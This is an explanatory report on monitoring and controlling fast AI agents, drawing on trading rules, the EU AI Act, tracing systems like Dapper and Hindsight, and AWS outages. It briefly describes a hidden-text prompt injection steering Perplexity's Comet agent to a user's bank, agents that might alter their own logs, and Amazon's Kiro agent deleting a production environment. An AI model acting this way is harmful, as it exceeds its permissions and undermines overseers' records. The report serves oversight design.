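In the United States, the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires many of the same pre-trade controls as the EU does. The SEC brought its case against Knight under this rule. A broker with access to an exchange must block orders that exceed preset credit limits or appear to have the wrong price or size. The broker must control these checks directly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. The rule sets no deadline in seconds for an alert.

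The SEC enforced its market access rule against Knight Capital even though the rule sets no numerical limits. Knight's account limit couldn't stop any orders, so it was clearly inadequate even without a legal figure to compare it with. A general duty can be effective if it is clear what the control must do.

The United States went further than requiring each firm to keep records. In 2012, after the flash crash, the SEC ordered exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database that follows orders in US shares and options from creation to execution or cancellation, much like a trace of the whole market. US rules allow less precise clocks than Europe's do. Brokers' clocks may be off by 50 milliseconds, so two brokers' clocks can differ by 100 milliseconds, and Knight's router averaged about 148 trades in that time.

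Running the database cost about $250 million a year by 2025, not counting what brokers spent on sending it their data. Brokers objected to the cost and to their share of it. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding arrangement, which would have let the exchanges pass their own share on to brokers. Other critics objected to the government tracking the trades of people who weren't suspected of anything, and warned that hackers would target the database. Earlier in 2025 the SEC had stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers.

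The same objections could apply to complete traces of AI agents, which may contain customers' messages and companies' documents. But poor records slow investigations, as when regulators spent months reconstructing the flash crash.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and most of its duties apply only to those it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Gardhouse and colleagues give both new dates, citing the Council of the EU.

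Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work in use. The Act specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as identifying a person in a crowd by their face. For other systems, it doesn't specify whether the log should contain every step or only the result, and it sets no limit on clock error.

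Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design systems that people can oversee effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice abnormal behavior and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Stopping the system has to leave it in a safe state. This is harder than cutting the power, because an agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave half the records in each place. Trading law similarly requires firms to avoid disrupting the market when they shut down a program.

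The overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This is practical when each match leads to one decision that can wait. Requiring two people to confirm every action of the example fleet would double the number of reviewers on duty to 60,000.

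Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These articles will not cover many of the fastest agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common kinds of agent with the EU laws that apply to them. It classes agents that rank job applicants as high-risk, but finance and accounting agents only if they judge creditworthiness. It does not list coding agents as high-risk. ESMA notes that AI trading programs aren't currently high-risk under the Act either, although the EU reviews the list every year. A fleet of coding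 agents inside an AI laboratory would probably be exempt as well.

### Responsibility without control

Some legal scholars doubt that this kind of oversight can work for autonomous agents at all. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation normally holds people responsible because they know the risks of what they do and can control them. An autonomous agent weakens both conditions. It chooses its own steps towards a goal, so its user may not foresee them, and it takes those steps without waiting for approval.

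The knowledge needed to prevent harm is also spread across several companies. A model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and those customers may never hear of the weaknesses. Some risks appear only when different companies' software interacts, so nobody may know about them beforehand. Reed and colleagues adopt the term "accountability gap" for the result, in which nobody can trace the harm to a person who could have prevented it.

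A company that has appointed an overseer has an obvious person to blame. If an agent sends 10,000 wrong letters in two minutes while its overseer is still reading the first alert, the company can point to an employee with the right training and a working stop button, even though that employee had no realistic chance to prevent most of the harm. Awareness of automation bias wouldn't have given the employee more time. The AI Act's duties fall on companies, not on individual overseers, but that doesn't protect the employee from discipline or dismissal.

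Gardhouse and colleagues likewise consider the Act's approach to oversight badly suited to systems that companies intend to run largely without people. But Article 14 requires oversight that is appropriate to the system's risks and autonomy, and it allows providers to build the measures into the system. A person doesn't have to approve every action, so a company could meet the duty with automatic limits and a few points at which a person has to decide.

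As part of such a design, Nannini and colleagues want the limits on an agent's access to be outside the language model. The model may propose any action, but separate software holds the credentials and refuses actions beyond the agent's permissions. For example, a customer-service agent could propose a refund of any size, but the payment system would reject anything above €200. A person can then oversee the agent at human speed by setting the limits, watching the totals and deciding when the agent may resume after a stop.

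This answers the claim that nobody can oversee a fast agent, but companies may not build such designs, and regulators may not know when one is good enough. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace. Standards could eventually supply the figures that the Act lacks, but in early 2026 the European standard for logging and human oversight was still a working draft, and the AI Office, the Commission body responsible for enforcing parts of the Act, had published no specific guidance on agents.

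The exposure formula offers a way to divide responsibility. If the example fleet takes 3,000 actions a second and its overseer needs 30 seconds to notice an alert and decide what to do, the agents will take 90,000 actions before the overseer can intervene. Whoever set the agents' limits and approved their release is responsible for those actions, while the overseer can fairly be held responsible for what happens afterwards. Reed and colleagues would keep the company that uses the agent primarily responsible, but would also hold developers and other suppliers responsible for the risks they helped to create.

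### How far the trading rules transfer

Trading rules can rely on simple numerical checks because every order has an instrument, a size and usually a price. A program can multiply the price by the size and compare the result with a limit almost instantly. This works even when an AI system is behind the order, because the firm doesn't need to understand the system's reasoning to reject an order that is too large. ESMA describes firms that use neural networks and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often without human intervention.

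The actions of general-purpose AI agents have no common unit. A coding agent might read a file, rewrite a program, install it on a server and send an email, all for one task. The email counts as one message whether it contains a lunch invitation or a list of customers' passwords. Some parts of the trading rules can still be useful:

| EU trading rule | Possible version for AI agents | Main difficulty |
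|---|---|---|
| Limits on order value and size | Limits on payments, deletions or emails sent | Many harmful actions have no meaningful size |
| Switch-off after a set number of runs | Pause after a set number of similar actions | Someone has to define "similar" |
| Immediate cancellation of unexecuted orders | Cancel queued tasks and withdraw credentials | Many actions take effect at once |
| Alert within five seconds | Alert when a count or total passes a limit | Judging the content of an action can take longer |
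| Reconciliation with outside records | Compare an agent's trace with the records of the systems it used | Some systems keep no independent record |
| Yearly assessment and stress test | Repeat the tests whenever the model or its tools change | The same agent can respond differently to the same test |

The limits transfer best to agents with narrow jobs. Suppose a fault makes the customer-service agent issue a wrong refund of €200 every 10 seconds. Each refund is within the limit for a single payment. If the payment system also caps total refunds at €5,000 an hour, it will stop the agent after 25 refunds, or just over four minutes. The company can work out this maximum loss of €5,000 in advance, as a trading firm can with its position limits.

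A coding agent is harder to limit in this way. A company can restrict which files the agent may edit and which servers it may reach, and it can hold a risky action for approval while the agent continues with others. But a short change to a permitted file can be a useful repair or a serious security flaw, and the company can't tell which by counting the changed lines. Nannini and colleagues suggest starting with a complete list of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This list would at least show which actions a company can limit by number and which need a person or another system to judge their content.

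ESMA warns that a series of small adjustments to a trading algorithm can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. Firms must test again after a material change, which includes retraining a machine-learning component. Similarly, an AI agent can behave differently when its instructions, stored notes or tools change, even if the model stays the same. A rule that required new tests only for a new model would miss those changes.

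AI agents also usually have no equivalent of an exchange. Trading firms send their orders to exchanges, which have their own monitors and can halt trading, as CME did in 2010 without knowing whose orders were responsible. An AI agent may send an email through one company, change a database at another and make a payment through a third. Each company can block the actions that reach it, but none sees the whole sequence.

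## Recording what fast agents do: from Google's Dapper to agent traces

Even inside one company, it can be hard to follow a sequence of actions from start to finish. At Google, a single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each built by a different team. If a search was slow, an engineer could see the total time but often couldn't tell which service had caused the delay. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google built to find out. By then the company had used Dapper for more than two years, and its collection program ran on almost all of Google's servers.

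### How Dapper built a trace

Dapper's basic unit is a span, the record of one piece of work, such as one server's reply to a request from another. A span contains a name, start and end times, its own ID and the ID of its parent, the span that caused it. All the spans from one search share a trace ID.

Suppose server A receives a search and sends requests to servers B and C, and C sends requests to D and E. The search as a whole is span 1, which has no parent. The requests to B and C are spans 2 and 3, with span 1 as their parent. The requests to D and E are spans 4 and 5, with span 3 as their parent. These records start out in logs on different machines, but a program can gather every span with the same trace ID and rebuild the tree from the parent numbers. If the search took 900 milliseconds and span 5 took 800 of them, the engineer should look at server E.

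The tree also helps with inaccurate clocks. A server can't receive a request before another server sends it, so the sender's timestamps limit when the receiver could have done the work, even if the receiver's clock is wrong.

Google's engineers put Dapper's recording code into a few libraries that nearly all the company's programs already used, so most teams didn't have to do anything. Sigelman and colleagues thought tracing would be fragile if it depended on every team's cooperation, because bugs and omissions would often break it. Still, a few programs communicated in ways that Dapper did not cover, and 73 applications out of thousands needed manual work to keep their traces connected.

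Recording also slowed the programs down. Google measured the effect on a group of web search servers:

| Share of requests traced | Change in average response time | Change in requests handled |
|---|---|---|
| All | +16.3% | −1.48% |
| 1 in 2 | +9.4% | −0.73% |
| 1 in 4 | +6.38% | −0.30% |
| 1 in 8 | +4.12% | −0.23% |
| 1 in 16 | +2.12% | −0.08% |
| 1 in 1,024 | −0.20% | −0.06% |

Tracing one request in 16 or fewer had an effect too small to detect, given measurement errors of 2.5% for response time and 0.15% for requests handled. Google's first production version of Dapper traced about one request in 1,024.

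Storage was another reason to sample. Even the sampled traces came to more than 1 terabyte a day, and engineers wanted to keep them for at least two weeks. Assuming a uniform sampling rate of one in 1,024, recording every trace would have produced about 1,000 terabytes a day. Spans averaged only 426 bytes because Dapper recorded the names of operations but not their contents, which might have included information that even Google's engineers had no right to see. Teams could add their own notes to a span.

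Sigelman and colleagues found that a sample this small was enough for most purposes. They argue that in a busy service, a notable pattern that appears once "will surface thousands of times". If a fault slows 10,000 searches, a sample of one in 1,000 will contain about ten of them, with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing none. Services with only dozens of requests a second could handle tracing all of them. Google was therefore moving to adaptive sampling, which aims for a set number of traces per unit of time instead of a fixed fraction of requests.

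### When to decide which traces to keep

Dapper selected which requests to record as they arrived, a method called head sampling. This adds little overhead because the system does almost no recording work for the requests it leaves out. But the selection happens before it is clear which requests will fail, so a failed request is no more likely to be recorded than any other.

With tail sampling, the system decides whether to keep a trace after the request has finished. It records every request and sends all the spans to a central collector, which keeps the traces that contain an error or a long delay. This makes the sample far more useful, but every machine has to produce and send records that the collector will mostly throw away.

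In *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2023), Zhang, Xie and colleagues propose retroactive sampling, a lower-overhead way to wait before deciding which traces to keep. They compare it to a car's dashboard camera that saves the last hour of footage after a sudden jolt. In their system, Hindsight, each machine writes full records to its own memory without sending them anywhere. If a program detects a symptom, such as an error code or a slow reply, it notifies a helper program on the same machine, which passes the trace ID to a coordinator. Each machine that handled the request has stored the address of the machine before it, so the coordinator can follow these addresses and collect each machine's part of the trace. If the coordinator doesn't collect the records, new ones eventually overwrite them.

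Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated system of 93 services, modelled on the traffic of the Chinese company Alibaba. They marked 1% of requests at random and measured how many of those each method captured in full.

| Method | Marked requests captured in full | Loss of peak capacity | Most network traffic used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | About 1% | Negligible | 1.4 MB a second |
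| Tail sampling | About 100% at 1,000 requests a second, 71% at 2,000, 28% at 3,000 | 14% | 78 MB a second |
| Retroactive sampling | 99–100% at every load | Under 3.5% | 2.6 MB a second |

Under load, the collector couldn't keep up with tail sampling, so machines dropped individual spans. A trace with missing spans is of little use, since a missing span may be the one that recorded the cause of the problem. At the highest load, tail sampling captured fewer complete traces than head sampling. Making the programs wait for the collector saved more traces but reduced peak capacity by 42%.

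Dapper's collection system avoided broken traces by turning each span's trace ID into a number between 0 and 1 and keeping the span only if the number was below a threshold. All spans in a trace have the same ID, so the system kept or discarded them together, even when they came from thousands of machines. Hindsight uses a similar calculation when it has more traces than it can send.

The 99–100% figure measures how well Hindsight retrieves traces once something triggers it, not how well it detects problems, because the test program told Hindsight directly which requests were marked. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues used a real symptom. They sent ten slow requests to a file storage system, which delayed the requests queuing behind them. A delayed request triggered Hindsight, which also fetched the traces of the ten requests before it. All ten slow requests were among the traces it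 saved. Retrieving earlier traces is useful for any monitor, because the action that raises an alarm may not be the one that caused the problem.

Retroactive sampling works only if the alarm comes quickly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Hindsight's standard 1 gigabyte of memory on each machine holds about a minute of records. With a tenth of that memory, Hindsight saved over 90% of traces when the alarm came three seconds late, but fewer than 20% when it came 6.4 seconds late.

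### Why rare harm needs complete records

The example fleet takes about 259 million actions a day. If one action in ten million is harmful, the fleet takes about 26 harmful actions a day. A uniform sample of one action in 1,000 would include a harmful one about every 39 days, and the fleet would take about 1,000 harmful actions in that time.

The same sample works well for measuring performance. It contains about 259,000 actions a day, so if 1% of all actions fail, the failure rate in the sample will usually be between 0.96% and 1.04%. An engineer can use it to see whether a tool has become slow or failures have doubled. Unlike the lost database, a particular slow action doesn't need its own record, because the record of a similar one will do.

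A larger sample catches proportionally more harmful actions, but keeping one action in ten would still miss nine-tenths of them. Tail and retroactive sampling do much better if the harm produces a symptom that a program can detect at once, but harmful actions often produce no such symptom. When the agent in the earlier example deleted the wrong database, the software reported success.

The internal Meta agent exposed data for two hours, many times longer than Hindsight can keep a busy web server's records in memory. Language-model agents write records more slowly, so their records would stay in memory longer, but probably not long enough. If 100 agents share a machine and each writes 50 kilobytes every 10 seconds, they fill 1 gigabyte in about 33 minutes.

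Another reason to keep the original record is that engineers may not be able to recreate it. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers on testing agents and related systems, points out that an agent can take different steps from the same starting state. A second run may therefore not repeat the mistake.

Two kilobytes per action is enough to record the time, the agent's identity, the tool, its target and the outcome. At that size, complete records of the example fleet would take up about 0.5 terabytes a day. At 50 kilobytes per action, which leaves room for much of the text the model read and wrote, they would take up about 13 terabytes a day. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues cite about a billion traces a day at Facebook, with several megabytes of data for each traced request, which implies thousands of terabytes a day.

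Storage is therefore not the main obstacle for a company that can afford such a fleet. Keeping the larger records for six months, the minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk systems, would take about 2,400 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, that would cost about $47,000 a month. Adding a search index like Dapper's, which was only 26% smaller than the traces, would raise the total to about $83,000 a month.

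Having a language model read everything would cost far more. These models process text in tokens of about four characters each, so 13 terabytes is roughly 3.2 trillion tokens. Even at an assumed 10 cents per million tokens, reading one day's records would cost over $300,000. A company can reasonably store everything and have an expensive monitor read only part of it, as long as the rest stays available when someone needs it.

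Google's other reason for sampling, that tracing slowed responses, hardly applies to these agents. Creating a span in Dapper took about 0.2 microseconds, which matters when a search involves thousands of spans and has to finish almost instantly. An agent in the example fleet takes 10 seconds over each action, so even if writing the record took a millisecond, it would slow the agent by only 0.01%.

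### What the trace of an AI agent must hold

A trace like Dapper's would show that an agent called a deletion tool at 14:02 and that the call took 80 milliseconds. The engineer investigating the lost database would need more. The trace should also include the prompt (the instructions and other text the model received), the exact tool call, including the name of the database, and the result. With these, the engineer can distinguish faults that would otherwise look the same. If an earlier search returned the wrong name, the search tool needs repair. If the search returned the right name and the agent entered another, the model made the mistake.

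The trace also has to identify the agent, its version, the credentials it used and any parent agent that gave it the task. If the parent passed on the wrong name, it may have given the same name to 20 other agents. An engineer who can find those agents from the trace can stop them before they act on that name.

Some models also write out their reasoning before they act. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls for monitoring this text for signs of unsafe plans. Developers should keep the text when it is available, but they also need a record of the tool call. The reasoning may explain why an agent meant to delete a test database, but the tool call shows which database it tried to delete.

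Companies need a common format if they want to use the same monitor for agents from different suppliers. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets formats for logs, metrics and traces, is working on one. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for each model call, which ends with a response or a request to use a tool. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add spans for creating an agent and giving it work.

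For a span in which an agent is given work, only the type of operation and the model's provider are always mandatory. The agent's name, ID and version and the conversation's ID are mandatory when available. Separate fields record the model the agent requested and the model that answered, which may differ. The agent's instructions and the chat history are recorded only if a company chooses to record them. Otherwise, the trace will have the same gap as Dapper's, because nobody will be able to tell from it what the agent was asked to do.

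The conventions were still unfinished in 2026. Greptime (2026), a database company, traces their changes from version to version, including the addition of reasoning tokens and new details about tool calls. In May the conventions still had the status "Development" and no public date for a stable version. The notice *Generative AI semantic conventions* on OpenTelemetry's site directs readers to a separate repository for the current text. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the move happened in June, and the new repository still had no official release on 21 August.

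An unfinished format can disable an alarm without anyone noticing. One version of the format replaced the field that identified the AI system with a differently named field for the provider. OpenTelemetry asks existing recording tools to keep using the old format until a customer switches, so two tools in the same company may use different names for the same information. An alarm that checks only for the old name will miss every agent whose records use the new one. Citigroup's market monitor failed in a similar way when it filtered out nearly all the suspension alerts it should have received.

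Links between agents can also break. When one agent starts another directly, the software can pass on the trace ID and record the parent. But if an agent leaves a message in a shared file and another acts on it an hour later, the connection is lost unless the message includes the trace ID. Google had to repair such breaks by hand in some applications, even though its programs followed fixed code. Agents that choose how to work will probably cause more of them.

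### Records the agent can't change

The simplest way to record an agent is to have its own software write the log, but logging may then fail when the agent does. Zhang and colleagues explain in their 2022 Hindsight preprint that ordinary tracing systems hold unsent records in the memory of the program they are tracing, so a crash destroys the records that might explain it. Hindsight keeps these records in memory managed by a separate helper program, so they survive a crash of the traced program but not a failure of the whole machine.

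An agent can also destroy its log by doing its job badly, for example by deleting old log files when asked to free up disk space. An agent following an attacker's instructions, or pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, might alter the log on purpose. Investigators can rely on a log only if the agent had no means of changing it. A separate program should therefore send the records to another machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The agent's credentials should give it no access to that machine.

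The records also have to leave the agent's machine quickly. Dapper first wrote spans to files on the local machine and then copied them to central storage. The copying usually took less than 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time the slowest 2% of the data could take many hours. Until the copy arrives, the only record is on the machine where the agent is working. For the most dangerous actions, such as deleting a database, a company could require central storage to confirm that it has the record before the agent proceeds. This would usually add only a fraction of a second.

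Engineers can also record an agent's activity from the operating system, beneath the agent's own software. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a tool that does this with eBPF, a technology for running small, automatically checked programs inside the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles programs' requests to open files, start other programs and use the network. The tool captures these requests and a readable copy of the agent's encrypted exchanges with the language model, so an engineer can compare what the agent set out to do with what happened on the machine. For example, the agent's trace might contain a single entry for running a clean-up script, while the kernel's records show that the script deleted 400 files and contacted an outside server.

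*AgentSight* describes the overhead of eBPF as minimal. Other kinds of low-level recording can have more overhead. Zhang and colleagues cite 5–15% for an Intel processor feature that records the processor's activity in great detail.

Recording from the operating system also misses what happens on other machines. If an agent deletes a database on another company's server, the agent's machine records only an outgoing network message. The company that runs the database has the record of the deletion. Reconciling the two sets of records, as trading firms must, would fill the gap.

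### How much to record for each action

Srikumar and Nguyen consider complete records impractical. In their example, a bank's agents check the identities and credit histories of new clients. They argue that records of every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange with other agents would cost too much to store and process. The bank wouldn't have all the data anyway, they add, because the model's developer, the credit agency and the other suppliers each hold part of it and don't share it. They recommend monitoring according to risk and keeping meaningful logs rather than a record of every step.

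The cost of storage seems a weak objection here. Suppose the bank takes on 5,000 clients a day and its agents take 100 actions for each of them. At 50 kilobytes an action, that is 25 gigabytes a day, which would fit on a phone. Commercial monitoring services may charge much more than plain storage costs, and paying people to investigate what the monitors find costs more still. Those are reasons for the bank to limit what it analyses, but it can still keep all the records.

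The objection that firms hold separate records is harder to answer. If a client complains about being wrongly rejected, the bank can see the question it sent to the credit agency and the answer it received, but not how the agency arrived at that answer. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format for recording which model the agent called, which tools it used and which data it accessed. This would make the records easier to combine, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to hand them over. The bank would need contracts that require this, agreed before anything goes wrong.

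The bank's traces would contain identity documents and credit histories, so privacy, already an issue for the Consolidated Audit Trail, is a better reason to record less than storage costs are. Srikumar and Nguyen want the format to include, from the start, rules on what companies log, who can see it and how long they keep it.

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a Partnership on AI report that Srikumar also worked on, grades risk in more detail. It proposes matching the strength of monitoring to the stakes of an agent's actions, how reversible they are, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. It rates access to sensitive data and changes to critical systems as high stakes, and scheduling and summarising as low. It classes payments, deletions and messages as irreversible. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions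 needs closer monitoring than one with fixed tools and no lasting memory.

The proposal is about detecting failures while agents run, but its three factors can also guide what to record. The last column of this table applies them to three examples:

| Action | Stakes | Reversibility | What the agent can do | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent summarises notes from a routine meeting | Low | Someone can correct the summary | Uses fixed tools, with no lasting memory | A short entry for every summary and full traces for a sample |
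| A customer-service agent refunds €200 | High for the customer's financial data, though the sum is small | Irreversible, though the company may recover the money | Uses fixed tools, with a cap on payments | The full trace of every refund, compared daily with the payment system's records |
| A coding agent deletes a database | High | Irreversible without a recent copy | Chooses its own tools and runs code | The full trace, stored on another machine before the deletion starts, plus the operating system's and database's logs |

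The Partnership's categories are too coarse to use one at a time. A €5 refund and a €5 million transfer are both irreversible payments, and an invitation to lunch is an irreversible message. A company that fully monitored every irreversible action would be monitoring nearly everything. It also needs to consider the stakes, and to set thresholds for actions with a meaningful size, such as payments.

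Grading an agent by its usual task is risky too. Srikumar and Nguyen mention a case in which hidden text on a webpage directed Perplexity's browsing agent, Comet, to a user's banking site. The agent could reach the user's bank even while doing a seemingly low-stakes task like reading a webpage. The grade should therefore depend mainly on what the agent can access, even if it rarely uses that access.

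A company often cannot know at the start of a task whether the agent will do anything dangerous. The coding agent may read files for an hour before it deletes the wrong database, and those files may explain the mistake. With retroactive sampling, the company could save the full trace whenever it contains a deletion, a payment or a message to someone outside the company, rather than when an error occurs. A program can recognise these actions by their type, without judging whether they are harmful.

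For the example fleet, a company could keep every trace in full for two weeks, which would take about 180 terabytes. After that, it could keep in full only the traces that contained such an action and reduce the others to short entries. If one trace in 20 contained one and all traces were equally long, the company would keep about 1.1 terabytes for each day of work instead of 13. Two weeks would have been more than enough for an exposure like Meta's, but not for a small, harmful change to a program that nobody noticed for three months, unless changes to important code were also on the list of triggers.

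## Automatic repair: two Amazon outages and agents that undo their changes

Good records help engineers find the cause of a fault, but someone or something still has to repair it. Cloud companies leave much of this work to software that replaces broken machines and redirects traffic without waiting for a person. This software also acts faster than people can review, so a faulty repair program can do as much damage as any other faulty agent.

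Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had such a failure at its Northern Virginia data centres in October 2025. Software that kept an internet directory up to date emptied an important entry and could not restore it. The outage lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October until 2:20 p.m. the next day.

### How the automation emptied a DNS record

The outage began with DynamoDB, a database service that many AWS customers and other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which lists the numerical addresses of the machines behind each name. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, far too many to update by hand.

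A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers, which spread requests across servers, and regularly writes a new plan for how much traffic each load balancer should get. Three other programs, called DNS Enactors, put the plans into effect. They work independently in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks that it is newer than the last one applied. It checks only once, at the start, which is normally enough because the updates take little time. That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

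1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the last plan and starts applying it, but delays force it to retry several updates.
2. The Planner meanwhile writes many newer plans, up to plan 150.
3. Enactor B quickly applies plan 150 everywhere, then starts a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
4. Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main record for the region and replaces plan 150 with plan 100. Its check is out of date by now, so it doesn't prevent this.
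5. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 100 for being too old. Since plan 100 is now in use, the record loses all its addresses.

Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order in which programs finish their steps. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a new plan, so the automation couldn't repair the damage and engineers had to do it by hand.

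Repeating the check immediately before each update would have stopped plan 100 from being applied. It could be even simpler to check the result and refuse any change that would leave a major service's record empty. Like a cap on the value of a trade, this check would work even if no one understood the race condition, but it would have to cover deletions as well as updates.

Ordinary testing can easily miss a fault that needs such unlucky timing. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, a software engineering newsletter, AWS plans to check even systems like this one with formal methods. These are mathematical techniques that can check every possible order of steps in a model of the software.

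### Fifty minutes to diagnose, fourteen hours to recover

Engineers had traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records by 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after it began. The outage had also disrupted some of AWS's internal tools, and engineers had to get these working before they could continue. They restored the records at 2:25 a.m., 107 minutes after the diagnosis, and customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes as their computers discarded saved copies of the empty record.

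The next problem was in EC2, AWS's service for renting servers. Servers already running kept working, but AWS couldn't start new ones. Its management software holds a lease on each physical machine, a temporary claim that it must renew every few minutes, and AWS starts new servers only on machines with a valid lease. Renewals depend on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring throughout the outage.

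When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to re-establish the expired leases, but there were so many that attempts timed out before it could finish them. Each failure added another attempt to the queue. Suppose the software can process 100 attempts a second, each attempt expires after 60 seconds, and 50,000 machines are waiting. It renews 6,000 leases in the first minute. The other 44,000 attempts expire, and 44,000 new ones join the queue behind them. If the software still has to process the expired attempts, that takes 440 seconds, by which time the new ones have expired too, so it keeps running at full capacity without renewing any more leases.

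AWS calls this congestive collapse and had no established procedure for recovering from it. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28. But the delay had created a backlog of network settings, so many new servers started without a working connection.

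Another repair system then made the outage worse. AWS's load balancers have automatic health checks that take faulty equipment out of service. These checks began to include new servers before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment was removed when it failed one check and returned when it passed the next. The extra work overloaded the checking system and triggered automatic failovers, which switch traffic away from a location that seems to have failed. The failovers took more working equipment out of service. Engineers ended the connection errors at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic failovers.

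| Problem | Began | Detected or diagnosed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty DNS record | 11:48 p.m. | 12:38 a.m. | 2:25 a.m. |
| Expired leases that the software couldn't renew | 2:25 a.m. | Not stated | 5:28 a.m. |
| Delayed network settings | 6:21 a.m. | Not stated | 10:36 a.m. |
| Health checks removing working equipment | 5:30 a.m. | 6:52 a.m. | 9:36 a.m. |

Diagnosing the original fault took about 50 minutes, less than 6% of the 14 and a half hours. A faster diagnosis could have saved more time than that, because fewer leases would have expired and the queue might never have collapsed. The repair took even longer for some customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service. Redshift automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired, and these replacements got stuck because EC2 couldn't start new servers. AWS restored the last of the affected Redshift systems at 4:05 a.m.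 on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the outage began.

AWS afterwards switched off the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans. It gave no date for turning them back on. Switching them off slowed the updates that add new capacity and steer traffic away from broken hardware, but that was probably a smaller risk than running programs that could make a mistake they couldn't repair.

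### The Kiro interruption

Two months later, in mid-December, an AWS service failed, reportedly for 13 hours, in an incident involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The Financial Times reported on it in early 2026, citing people familiar with the matter. According to a summary of the report in The Standard, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes to a system that customers used, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the machines, software and settings in which the service ran.

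Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and that this could have happened with any tool or with manual work. The incident affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. According to The Decoder, the company also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

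Both accounts could be true, since the role allowed Kiro to delete the environment and Kiro could still have made the decision to delete it. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have made the same mistake by hand. But an agent that chooses its own steps may use a permission that nobody expected it to need, so excess permissions are riskier when an agent has them.

Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration, so the 13-hour figure comes only from the newspaper's sources. Its reply also didn't include a trace, so outsiders can't tell what the engineers asked Kiro to do or whether anyone approved the deletion.

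It is also unclear whether there was a second incident. The Financial Times reported at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools and, according to GeekWire, said Amazon had acknowledged the second. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. These statements would be consistent if something had failed without affecting AWS's customers.

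A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over failures of Amazon's shopping site. According to press reports summarised by Fortune (2026), an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference before staff met to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that AI-written code caused none of them.

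*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research, cites a study by Al Hasan and Biswas that confirmed 547 safety failures by coding agents among 16,586 reported issues. Over 65% of these failures occurred during bug fixing or setup. Repairs may be riskier for agents than other tasks, but this figure doesn't show that, because agents may spend most of their time on bug fixing and setup.

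After the December interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use. A colleague can take a few minutes to decide whether a task requires permission to delete an environment, and that decision then limits everything the agent does.

### Limiting the damage from a bad repair

Companies can also limit how much a repair program changes before anyone notices a mistake, for example with a rate limit, which caps the number of actions in a given period. AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Suppose a service has 30 machines and the limit is three removals every 10 minutes. If the checks wrongly report that 20 machines are broken, 27 remain in service after the first three removals. But if the 20 machines are broken, 17 of those 27 will keep failing requests until the program or an engineer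 removes them. The right limit depends on whether removing healthy machines or keeping broken ones would do more harm.

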